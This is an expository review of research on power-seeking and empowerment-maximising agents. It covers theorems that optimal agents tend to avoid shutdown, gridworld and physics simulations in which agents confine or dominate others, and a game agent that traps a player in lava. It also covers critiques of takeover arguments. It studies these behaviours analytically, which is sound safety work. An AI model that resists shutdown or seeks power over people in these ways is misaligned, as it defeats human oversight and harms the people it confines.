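POWER and empowerment both rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off. An agent with ten states to choose from can usually find one that suits its goal, so another ninety raise its POWER by only 0.08. Those ninety states raise empowerment by 3.32 bits, as much as going from one state to ten. When rewards are spread evenly like this, an agent with an ordinary goal soon has nearly all the options it can use, while a self-empowering agent keeps benefiting from more.

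A world with one final state to the left and two to the right is enough to show the main argument. The agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches, so in the long run only that state's reward matters. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3, whatever the shape of the distribution.

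We can get the same answer by counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four.

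Counting also works when the rewards are not independent. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the reward of the left-hand state with that of one state on the right makes going right best. Swapping the rewards in different functions gives different results. So among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, which Turner and colleagues call an orbit, those that make going left best cannot outnumber those that make going right best.

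The general theorem applies this to larger worlds. Suppose that one action opens a set of options containing a copy of those opened by another, and that the agent can reach either set only by taking the corresponding action now. Then, for any probability distribution over goals, at least as many of its rearrangements make the first action more likely to be optimal than the second as make it less likely. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend to end up in parts of the world that offer more states, or cycles of states, in which they can remain indefinitely. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so they tend to avoid it.

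"Tend" here means only that at least half of the rearrangements that favour one side or the other favour keeping options open, when every rearrangement counts equally. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The figure of 2/3 therefore describes the set of possible goals, and would be the probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if its developers picked its goal at random.

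An optimal agent also does not always go where its POWER is highest. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. The position with more POWER may be a detour for an agent that already knows its goal.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

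Real AI systems rarely behave optimally or see the full state of the world, and Turner and Tadepalli assume neither. They consider any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. For two sets of outcomes, A and B, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging the setting can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then among all the rearrangements of any given setting (its orbit), at least n times as many lead to B as lead to A.

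Whether the theorem applies to a program depends partly on how well the program explores. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects items from a series of dangerous rooms. The learning program DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. A program that explores well enough can find a sword further on. If a high reward for keys keeps that program in the first room, swapping the rewards for keys and swords makes it leave.

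Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because developers want methods that can teach many different tasks. If so, sufficiently capable methods would produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings, a step they base on examples. They also list cases where the results give no cause for concern, including a system whose goals match human interests and a procedure that isn't retargetable.

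### When an AI and a person share a grid

None of these theorems includes a second agent whose options we could count. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but acknowledge they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why this happens. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, investigated the two-agent case in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

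Harris models a person as an agent H and a powerful AI as an agent A, and draws many pairs of goals at random. For each pair, H learns an optimal policy while A moves at random. Harris then freezes H's policy and trains A to behave optimally against it. The freeze represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour is effectively fixed. Averaging over all the pairs of goals gives a POWER figure for each agent at every combination of positions. A negative correlation between the two sets of figures means that positions that suit the AI tend to be bad for the person.

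When the person and the AI had identical goals on a three-by-three grid where they could share a cell, the correlation between their POWER was exactly 1. The person did best when the AI stood in the central cell, where it had the most options, because it would use them for the shared goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the person did better with the AI in a corner. Harris also mixed the two cases in different proportions and found that the correlation in POWER stayed negative until the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2, though that figure depends on the method of mixing.

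Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and kept their goals unrelated. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether the two could occupy the same cell:

| Discount factor | POWER correlation, agents can share a cell | POWER correlation, agents can't share a cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
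| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Banning agents from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, since both lost options when they stood next to each other, but increased it between far-sighted agents. A far-sighted AI had its highest POWER when the person was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the way out. The person's POWER was low in the same positions. This pattern appeared fairly suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

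Blocking the exit would have left the AI with fewer options of its own, because it would have had to stand there. In a comment on his first post, Harris explained that the AI did better by keeping its own options open than by confining the person, but that it still valued being able to confine them. In the terms defined earlier, an AI in that position dominates the person without trapping them, provided the person can't get past in time.

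The negative correlations are weaker evidence of conflict than they look. In these experiments, a goal assigns a separate random reward to every pair of positions, so each agent cares where the other stands even when neither can block the other. If each agent cared only about its own cell and the two could share cells, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation would be zero. The corridor result is stronger evidence, because there the AI gains from being able to restrict the person's movements.

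A correlation also doesn't measure how much the person loses. In one comparison between short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the person's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with it at a junction, a difference of about 4 per cent. Freezing the person's policy probably exaggerates their weakness, since a real person who saw the AI approaching might leave the corridor. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples.

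### From options to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the step from these results to human disempowerment is much larger than it seems. Showing that power would help with many goals doesn't show that many agents would pursue it. It is harder still to show that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and the argument for catastrophe depends on that claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying every rival.

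Thorstad first objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not show that an agent would take over, because an agent can avoid shutdown without doing so. POWER is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. To show that people would lose out, we would need to know the agent's goal and how achieving it would affect them.

He also doubts that the threat would last, because the theorem depends on representing shutdown as one state. Suppose that designers replace this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the same theorem implies that the agent would go in under most goals. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard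 all the states of Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad accepts that this is plausible, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks an AI with even a moderate ability to learn morality would be in a similar position.

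Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a partial answer. They expect different reward settings to train different goals into an agent. If so, some rearrangements would correspond to agents that a developer might produce. Turner and colleagues add that even designers who are trying may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Neither paper estimates how often training would go wrong in this way. Thorstad is right that the counting argument can't establish that probability, but his objection doesn't show that it is low.

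In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, but still finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. He finds that such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

The bias towards later choices depends on the agent being able to choose among the outcomes, not just on how many there are. Suppose that, in the world with one final state on the left and two on the right, a coin toss rather than the agent decides which right-hand state it reaches. The agent must then compare the reward on the left with the average of the two on the right. If the distribution of rewards is symmetric about its mean, going right is better with probability 1/2, so the larger side no longer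 has an advantage.

The size of these biases also matters. Gallow explained in an online discussion that by "bias" he means only that a choice has a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of available choices. If an agent has 1,000 choices and a bias triples the chance of one of them, that chance is still only 0.3 per cent. He concludes that such an agent is very unlikely to take steps to eliminate others.

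Gallow's low figure depends on assuming that how much an agent wants one possible world is independent of how much it wants any other. Most goals we can describe don't fit that assumption. An agent that wants paperclips will rank nearly all the worlds with many paperclips above nearly all those with few, and the choices that lead to many paperclips may have a lot in common. If acquiring resources reliably gave an agent more choices later, the bias that Gallow did find would favour acquiring them. His disagreement with Bostrom therefore depends partly on what resources allow an agent to do.

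### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes a claim about AIXI that would mean ordinary reward-seeking agents are much more like self-empowering agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that no real computer could run. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, uses its experience to weight them, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces much of this search by predicting its own future actions and learning from the results.

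Hayashi and Takahashi start from a term that measures the gap between the optimal policy and Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour. They combine it with the mutual information between actions and outcomes:

variational empowerment = mutual information − gap

As Self-AIXI learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. The paper concludes that AIXI maximises empowerment, and that an agent may therefore seek power even when power brings it no extra reward.

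The conclusion doesn't follow, because the maximum in the paper's equation is over the agent's model of its own behaviour. Improving that model closes the gap, but the derivation doesn't imply that the agent will move to a state where the mutual information is higher. Suppose the greatest reward is inside a locked cell where no action makes any difference. The optimal policy is to enter the cell and stay there. Self-AIXI eventually learns to predict that it will do this, and the gap falls to zero. Its variational empowerment is then zero bits, the maximum possible in the cell.

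Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent with a bonus for empowerment would prefer the region with more control, but they would still need to show that AIXI has such a bonus. Their paper contains no experiments and no second agent, so it provides no evidence about how such an agent would affect people.

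### An agent that wants options for their own sake

The theorems on POWER and retargetability estimate how often agents with other goals would want more options. We don't need that estimate for a self-empowering agent, because its designers have already made having options its goal. Thorstad's objection to counting rearrangements and Gallow's point about small probabilities therefore don't apply to such an agent. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The formula for empowerment provides one here, since anything that raises the agent's score promotes its goal.

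A self-empowering agent would also behave differently from the agents in the theorems. It would take the detour in Turner's thesis if its measure of options ranked the two positions as POWER does, whereas most reward-maximising agents in that example would not take it. In the world of bits, it would have no reason to burn region H to improve region A, because it could no longer set a burned bit to 0 or 1. But it would have a reason to stop the people in H from burning bits if it could sense those bits and expected to be able to change them.

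Dreamland would probably not contain such an agent either. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states, and the agent stands at the entrance with a horizon of three steps and ten states within reach outside. If it waits, it can reach 1,010 states, which gives it 9.98 bits. If it enters, it can reach 1,000, which gives it 9.97 bits, so it does best by staying at the entrance. The difference is so small that a modest bonus for entering would outweigh it, but without one the agent would keep shutdown available and never use it.

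The theorems leave open how the agent's search for options affects the people around it. They treat people, if they include them at all, as part of the environment, so they can't be used to determine whether a person's presence adds to the states the agent can reach or takes some away. Harris and Suo's maze comes closest to an answer. Their AI was maximising rewards, and POWER only described how well placed it was to do so. An AI that had POWER as its objective would have a reason to seek positions from which it could shut the person in the corridor.

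## What happens in simulations when agents keep their own options open beside others?

The person in the five-cell corridor stood still while we counted the robot's options, and Harris and Suo froze the person's policy before training their AI. Other researchers have let two or more agents act in the same world, with at least one maximising its own freedom of action. In some of these simulations a strong agent holds a weak one down, while in others the agents ignore or help each other. Differences between the set-ups may partly explain these results.

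### How one agent's actions become another's noise

Suppose two people each have a switch, and a light they share is on whenever the switches are in different positions. They set their switches at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. If one of them always leaves the switch down, the other decides whether the light is on and has one bit of empowerment. If one of them sets the switch at random, the light is on half the time whatever the other does, so the other has zero bits. If they take turns leaving the switch down, each can have half a bit on average. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, works through an abstract version of this case, in which two senders share one channel.

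The light is an extreme example of a common problem. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, describe a shared environment as a "choke point", because the effects of both agents' actions have to pass through it before either agent can sense them. Usually only one agent at a time can have its maximum influence, unless each acts on a separate part of the world. Coordinating their actions can increase the pair's total influence, but in a search of about 1.5 million small channels, coordination never more than doubled that total.

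Tristan Shah, Daniel Polani, Ilya Nemenman and Stas Tiomkin apply the same idea to agents that move continuously in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Each agent treats its own actions as a signal and everyone else's as noise. If an agent senses only one quantity, such as its own angle, their formula for its empowerment comes down to:

E = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + I))

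S is the variation the agent can produce in what it senses, N is the noise in its sensor, and I is the variation other agents can produce in what it senses. With S = 15 and N = 1, the agent has 2 bits of freedom of action when it is alone (I = 0) and 1 bit when a neighbour's interference raises I to 4.

The neighbour's ability to disturb the agent is enough to cause this loss, whether or not the neighbour uses it, because empowerment measures what agents could do. A self-empowering agent therefore benefits from anything that weakens its neighbour's influence over it, even if the neighbour is harmless.

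To find these values, the program works out the best mix of actions for each agent, given everyone else's mix, and repeats the process until it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own mix. Each agent then takes the action that would most increase its empowerment if the others did nothing at that moment. No agent considers how another might respond, so the method leaves out threats, bargains and retaliation. Bales gave these among the reasons a powerful AI might prefer trade to force.

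### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own hinge, senses only its own angle, and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. Standing upright gives a pendulum a lot of empowerment, because a small push in either direction makes a large difference to where it ends up. They varied the maximum torque, or twisting force, available to each agent and recorded which pendulums stood up.

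When one agent was much stronger than the other, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. When their torques were similar, both could stand upright at once. Below a torque of about 0.5, in the simulation's units, neither managed to stand up.

The stronger agent dominates the weaker one in the sense defined earlier, because how far the weaker pendulum can move depends on what the stronger one does. The stronger agent's objective doesn't refer to the other pendulum, and the agent doesn't sense the other's angle. It holds the weaker pendulum down because the tendon connects them and it is strong enough to overpower the other.

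It is harder to tell whether the stronger agent gains from having its neighbour down. A dominant agent generally had more empowerment than either agent had when both pendulums stood upright, which suggests an incentive to dominate. But the comparison is between pairs with different torques, and a dominant agent's weaker neighbour also interferes less. The extra empowerment may therefore come from the neighbour's weakness, from holding it down, or from both.

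In a second version, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent still maximised its own. The left pendulum stood upright over a much wider range of torques than when both agents were selfish. Giving the helper more torque allowed even weaker partners to stand, whereas a stronger neighbour was a threat in the selfish version.

These are simple machines, and a pendulum counts as upright if it is within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical. The weaker agent also cannot detach the tendon. A person in a similar position might be able to leave, which would end the stronger agent's control over them.

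### A bathroom and a well

Both pendulums can stand up if they are evenly matched, but some resources can't be shared at all. Capdepuy uses two small puzzles to show how much the outcome depends on the kind of place the agents are competing for or avoiding.

In the first, two agents stand outside a bathroom that holds one. Each can stay where it is or change places, but neither can enter while the other is inside. In the second, the bathroom is replaced by a well, and an agent that goes in can't get out unless the other helps it. The agents take turns to act, both can see where everyone is, and we count options one step ahead.

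| Situation | Bathroom: A's empowerment | Bathroom: B's empowerment | Well: A's empowerment | Well: B's empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both outside | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A inside | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| B inside | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the bathroom puzzle, the pair does best if both agents stay outside. Agent A has one bit whether it is inside or out, but if it waits outside, B might go in and leave it with nothing. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, A can expect 0.9 bits outside and 1 bit inside. So A has a reason to go in and stay there, which leaves B with no options. A gains nothing from B's loss and is only protecting the option it already had.

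Neither agent wants to be in the well, so Capdepuy classifies the second puzzle as collaborative. But if A is already in the well, B has one bit whether or not it helps A out. Capdepuy notes that B therefore has no incentive to help. This is harm by indifference, in the terms used for the five-cell corridor.

A is worse off when B looks further ahead. Suppose B counts its options over two steps while A does nothing. If A is in the well, B can leave it there, help it out, or help it out and then go in itself, which makes three possible final states, or 1.58 bits. If A is already out, B can only stay out or go in, which makes two states, or 1 bit. B therefore has more options when A is in the well, which gives it an incentive to leave A there. The formula counts all three options equally, even though B would be foolish to strand itself.

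### When agents fight over control or share it

The puzzles don't cover agents that act at the same time. Capdepuy studied this case in a world with two states. In one, agent A has nearly all the control over which state comes next, and in the other, agent B does. He tried many policies for each agent and looked for Nash equilibria.

There was only one equilibrium, and it gave each agent about 0.06 bits of influence. Other pairs of policies would have given each about 0.15 bits, but in every such pair at least one agent could gain by changing its policy alone. At the equilibrium, A repeats one action forever and B repeats another, each trying to pull the world into the state it controls. They are equally strong, so neither dominates, but both have less than half the influence they could have had.

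Capdepuy then changed the world so that one state gave both agents a lot of control and the other gave both of them little. This world had four equilibria, which gave each agent 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits. The highest was also the best result possible under any arrangement, so selfish agents can do as well as possible when the same situation suits them both. But they can also get stuck at 0.16 bits, since neither can improve on that by changing alone.

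In a more elaborate example, two agents climb a mountain with six levels. From the top, an agent can climb down to any level in one step, so it has the most options there. An agent that climbs alone succeeds one time in ten and falls back a level three times in ten. If the other agent is just above and helps, the climber succeeds seven times in ten. The obvious plan is for them to take turns helping each other up.

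When Capdepuy's search program adjusted both agents' policies to maximise their combined empowerment, it usually reached 1.55 bits per agent, with closely coordinated actions. When it adjusted each agent's policy in turn to benefit that agent, it didn't reliably find this solution. It moved back and forth between solutions, two of which gave 0.66 and 1.10 bits per agent. Capdepuy couldn't tell whether the selfish search failed because of the search method or because the agents looked only one step ahead. An agent that helps another up is rewarded later, when the other helps it in return, so an agent looking one step ahead doesn't take that reward into account.

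The cooperation that Wissner-Gross mentioned in his io9 interview came from a simulation with a longer time horizon. He and Freer put two disks in separate compartments and gave each its own force towards higher causal path entropy. An object lay out of reach, and the disks could bring it closer only by pulling on a string together. Without being programmed to cooperate, they synchronised their movements, pulled the object in, and then pushed it about.

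The task favoured cooperation, however, because neither disk could get the object alone, and neither could seize the other's compartment or stop the other from moving. Wissner-Gross and Freer showed that selfish agents will work together when each needs the other. Their simulation doesn't show what a disk would do if it could get the object without its partner.

### Reshaping a world that others might use

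An agent can also change what others are able to do without meeting them. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a world of blocks loosely based on the game Minecraft. The world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. The agent could move, pick up one block at a time, and put it down or destroy it. Before each move, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in its model of the world and counted the locations it could reach. It then took the action that, by this estimate, would let it reach the most locations.

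Salge and colleagues gave the same program three bodies. One could climb a single block, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. After 1,000 turns, the climber had usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases. The flyer had cleared away the blocks in the middle, since blocks only got in its way. The non-climber mostly left the ground as it was, because it would have been stuck at the bottom of any hole it dug.

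At each turn, Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same place. The world that the climber built gave the other two bodies less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's world also suited the others badly. But for a while, the climber's half-finished structures suited a flyer well, and the non-climber had less empowerment than the others even in the world it had arranged for itself.

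These simulations had no second agent who could object, move the blocks back or be in the way. The comparison shows how an agent's building work would affect someone who arrived later. Whether that person benefits depends on how much their body resembles the builder's. The staircase would not help a wheelchair user, but, as Salge and colleagues point out, another climber could use it at once.

In another of their experiments, lava slowly spread across a world more than twice the size. The agent sometimes built an island in the lava, sometimes dug tunnels to escape it, and sometimes stopped it with a dam and a trench. These runs had the same starting point and objective, and differed only in which action sequences the agent happened to sample. The dam might have saved someone at the other end of the world, but the island would not have. The agent's objective gave it no reason to prefer one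 over the other if both left its own options the same.

In the experiments, the non-climber stayed on the surface but still counted the places it could reach by digging, including places it could never get back from. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could return to where it started. In the well example, this rule would remove B's incentive to leave A in the well. B can't put A back once A is out, and can't get out of the well by itself, so it would count one state whether A was in the well or out of it. B would be indifferent to A again, which is an improvement, but with no reason to help, it would still leave A in the well.

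### What a flock does depends on what its members sense

With more agents, perhaps none is strong enough to dominate, but the group can still form a pattern that no member chose. Shah and colleagues simulated 125 agents moving at constant speed across a flat world whose opposite edges join up. They started with a standard flocking model, in which each agent turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, and gave each agent a steering control and a sensor for its own heading.

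Without the added control, the agents soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily. An agent in an aligned flock has little control over its heading because its neighbours keep pulling it back into line. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock formed a band across the world, with two streams moving in opposite directions. It never settled on one direction, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

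This comes close to mutual indifference. The agents have equal abilities, and their only conflict is that each one's pull on its neighbours' headings acts as noise for those neighbours. The pull also fades quickly with distance. In the measurements, agents in the nearest range affected each other about 700 times as strongly as agents in the next range out.

A single change of objective ended the equality. In a flock of 100, Shah and colleagues made one agent the leader and had the other 99 maximise the leader's empowerment. The leader moved against the flock while the others lined up with each other. The leader's empowerment rose, and the others gave up much of their freedom to choose a direction.

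Charlesworth and Turner (2019) had already produced a more familiar kind of flock from a very similar objective. In their model, as Shah and colleagues describe it, each agent has a simple retina and acts to keep as many different future views open as it can. The agents stayed together, moved in the same direction and avoided collisions, although none of these behaviours was part of the objective.

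What the agents sense probably explains much of the difference. An agent that counts different views has a reason to stay near others, because it would see only empty space if it flew off alone. Neighbours are of no use to an agent that senses only its own heading. The two models also differ in how their agents move and plan, so we can't attribute the whole difference to sensing.

Capdepuy tested the effect of sensing more directly by giving agents a sensor that detected only how many other agents were nearby. On a line with one other agent, an agent with this sensor had no empowerment if the other agent took up no space, because there was then nothing to detect. In a gridworld with many agents, empowerment was highest at a moderate density, because an agent with too few neighbours had little to sense and one with too many could hardly move.

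Capdepuy also used a search program to find the best arrangement of 50 agents on a grid of 100 cells, when each could sense its neighbours in four directions. The result was a checkerboard in which every agent had an empty cell on each side and each of its five actions led to a different sensor reading. This gave each agent 2.32 bits of empowerment, as much as an agent that senses its own position has on open floor. When agents in a similar world maximised their own empowerment locally, they formed a wide range of patterns but generally didn't reach high levels of empowerment.

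An agent with such a sensor has a reason to keep others around, because it needs them nearby to sense the effects of its actions, but this need gives it no reason to leave them free. In the checkerboard calculation, one agent moves at a time while all the others stay put. The others serve as landmarks, and a neighbour who can't move is at least as good a landmark as one who can.

### An agent, a pet and a fence

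Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe one result as a basic form of altruism. Their agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, so it seeks variety in its own actions and, if the weight β is above zero, in what happens next. It shares a five-by-five gridworld with a pet that moves at random. A fence can close off the middle column. Only the agent can walk through the fence or use the lever in one corner that opens and closes it.

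The researchers varied β from 0 to 1, kept the weight on the agent's own actions at 1, and ran 70 simulations of 2,000 steps at each setting. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. With β at 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, and the pet roamed the whole arena.

When β is 0, the lever only gives the agent one more possible action when it is standing in that corner. The agent has no reason to prefer an open fence to a closed one, so the pet's confinement is a side effect. When β is above 0, the agent also scores higher when the pet's next position is harder to predict, which happens when the pet has more room. For example, a pet beside the fence and away from the top and bottom walls has six possible next positions, including staying put, when the fence is closed (2.58 bits of variety) and nine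 when it is open (3.17 bits). To leave the fence open, the agent uses the lever less and so gives up some of its own variety of action.

The agent gives something up and the pet benefits, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues rightly put "altruistic" in quotation marks. The agent's score depends on how unpredictable the pet's movements are. The same term led their occupancy agent into the noisy room, where there was nobody to help. A machine that threw the pet around at random would raise the score just as well as an open fence, even though the pet would have no control over where it went.

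Unlike a pet that moves at random, a person may also walk straight to a chair and sit there reading, which exercises their freedom but adds almost no variety to the agent's world. If the agent could predict their actions, it would gain nothing from an open door and might even do better by disturbing them. To be altruistic, the agent would have to value what others can choose to do, and the occupancy formula has no term for that.

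The sign of β also matters. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β approximates empowerment, because it makes the agent prefer predictable outcomes. They didn't try this with the pet, but their formula implies that such an agent would rather have the fence closed, since a penned pet is easier to predict. The approximation probably exaggerates the danger here. The pet never blocks the agent or obscures the results of its actions, so an agent that maximised empowerment itself would have little reason to care where the pet was. It would have a reason to pen the pet in if the pet kept getting in its way.

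### What decides between dominance, indifference and cooperation

Agents can dominate or help each other only if they affect each other. The effect can be indirect. For example, the climber's staircases would affect a later visitor who never met it. When agents do affect each other, whether their interests conflict depends largely on scarcity. The bathroom has room for only one, so an agent can protect its own options only by taking the other's. Both agents fit at the top of the mountain, and each gets there more easily with the other's help.

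Relative strength determines who loses from a conflict. Capdepuy's evenly matched agents both lost influence by fighting over a world that neither could control, but the stronger pendulum did not. Strength is especially important to the argument about takeover, which assumes an agent far more capable than the people around it. Selfish agents in these simulations cooperated most readily when each could do something the other needed, and a much stronger agent may need very little from others.

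The same neighbour can be an obstacle, an irrelevance or an asset to an agent, depending on what the agent senses. Designers can change what it senses more easily than they can change the other conditions. But sensing other people doesn't make an agent respect their freedom, as the checkerboard and the pet both show. An agent can benefit from people's presence or movements and still be indifferent to whether they can move or whether they chose their movements.

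The selfish agents had no reason to protect a neighbour's options unless that also served their own. In the pendulum experiment, the stronger agent reliably used its strength to help the weaker one stand only after Shah and colleagues made the weaker agent's empowerment its objective.

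## Can an agent value its own freedom and a person's at the same time?

Each agent in the pendulum experiment had a single objective, either its own empowerment or its neighbour's. A designer can also give an agent a weighted sum of the two, so that it will give up some of its own freedom to protect someone else's. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) does this for a companion in a video game. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the weight given to the person's freedom, and a weight that protects people from a weak agent may not protect them from a powerful one.

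### The companion's objective

NPCs, or non-player characters, are the figures in a game that the computer controls. Most follow scripts, which tend to fail in situations the programmer didn't foresee. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would help the player in any game without a script. It gives each available action a score and takes the action with the highest:

score(a) = α_P E_P + α_T E_T + α_C E_C

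E_P is the player's expected empowerment after action a, and E_C is the companion's. E_T is transfer empowerment, the greatest amount of information that the companion's actions could carry about what the player later senses. The three α's are weights. Guckelsberger and colleagues call the rule coupled empowerment maximisation.

The player's term is meant to make the companion protect the player and stay out of the way. The companion's own term keeps it in working order so it can keep helping. The transfer term keeps it where it can make a difference to the player, which doesn't have to be nearby. A companion that can unlock doors from a distant terminal might be most useful if it stays there.

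Guckelsberger and colleagues found by experiment that weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion worked. To score an action, the companion simulates how enemies would respond and what the player might do next. It then works out how much influence each of them would have over a further two moves. The formula doesn't include the player's goal and relies instead on the assumption that having more options will help the player achieve it.

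### How the companion behaved

In the test game, the player had to reach an exit in a small dungeon. The player, the companion and the enemies took turns moving one cell, shooting or waiting.

When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion shot the enemy, even if the enemy was no threat to the companion. Any positive weight on the player's empowerment was enough, because helping did not reduce the companion's own empowerment in that position.

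In another scenario, the player left the room through a narrow corridor. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the room, because a corridor offers few ways to move. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, the companion followed the player. It tended to stand diagonally from the player, close enough to help but without blocking any of the four directions the player could move in.

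The hardest test put the player and the companion in danger at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion dodged its own attacker first and let the player take the damage, then killed the player's attacker before dealing with its own. But if the next shot would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself.

The transfer term falls to zero if either the companion or the player dies, so the companion compares 0.5 times the player's empowerment with 0.2 times its own. Under the formula, it will die for the player unless its own empowerment is more than two and a half times the player's.

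### Two failures

The companion protected the player only if it planned more moves ahead than the player had health points. In this game, as in many others, a character with one health point can do everything a healthy one can. A wound therefore did not change the player's empowerment until death was only a move or two away.

Salge described the consequences in Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017). If the player had ten health points, the companion ignored the loss of the first eight or nine, and because of this indifference it occasionally shot the player itself. Salge mentioned giving the player's empowerment more weight than the companion's, but that alone can't fix the problem, because a wound that doesn't change the player's empowerment counts for nothing at any weight. Making wounded characters less capable did address the problem. A character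 with half its health left now fails at half of what it tries, so every wound lowers its empowerment.

The companion also kept out of the player's line of fire, because it treated all the player's possible moves as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this with a "trust" rule, which makes the companion disregard moves by the player that would destroy it.

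The trust rule suits a game in which the player has no reason to shoot a helpful companion. It is less suitable for a robot that people may need to switch off, because it makes the robot plan as though nobody will stop it. But removing the rule would give the robot a reason to avoid anyone who can stop it, because its goal still includes its own freedom of action.

### Changing the sign

The same approach can produce an adversary. In another 2016 paper, *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues put a plus sign in front of the other agent's empowerment for support, or a minus sign for antagonism. They pointed out that antagonism can be useful, as when a drawing program challenges an artist by showing the canvas only in shades of grey, but they didn't test either version.

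Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, tested a negative weight on the player's empowerment in an extended version of the dungeon game. The agent looked three steps ahead, with weights of 0.5 on its own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on transfer empowerment.

On a platform with lava on every side, the agent moved close to the player and blocked their movement. When the researchers let it push the player, it pushed them into the lava and blocked every route back. When the researchers also let it heal the player, it still pushed them into the lava, but healed them just enough to keep them alive when they were close to death. The player never had enough health to get back to the platform.

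The healing agent trapped the player, who was alive but had almost nowhere to go. It kept the player alive for its own benefit, because it could affect a living player. The robot that could sense the person in the five-cell corridor had a similar reason to keep them alive and removable. When Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced the weight on the agent's own empowerment, the agent let the player die.

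The agent could also do harm from a distance. In one level, the player had to walk past three turrets to reach the exit, while the agent stood behind a wall near the switches that fired them. It chose the right switch each time and waited while the player was between turrets.

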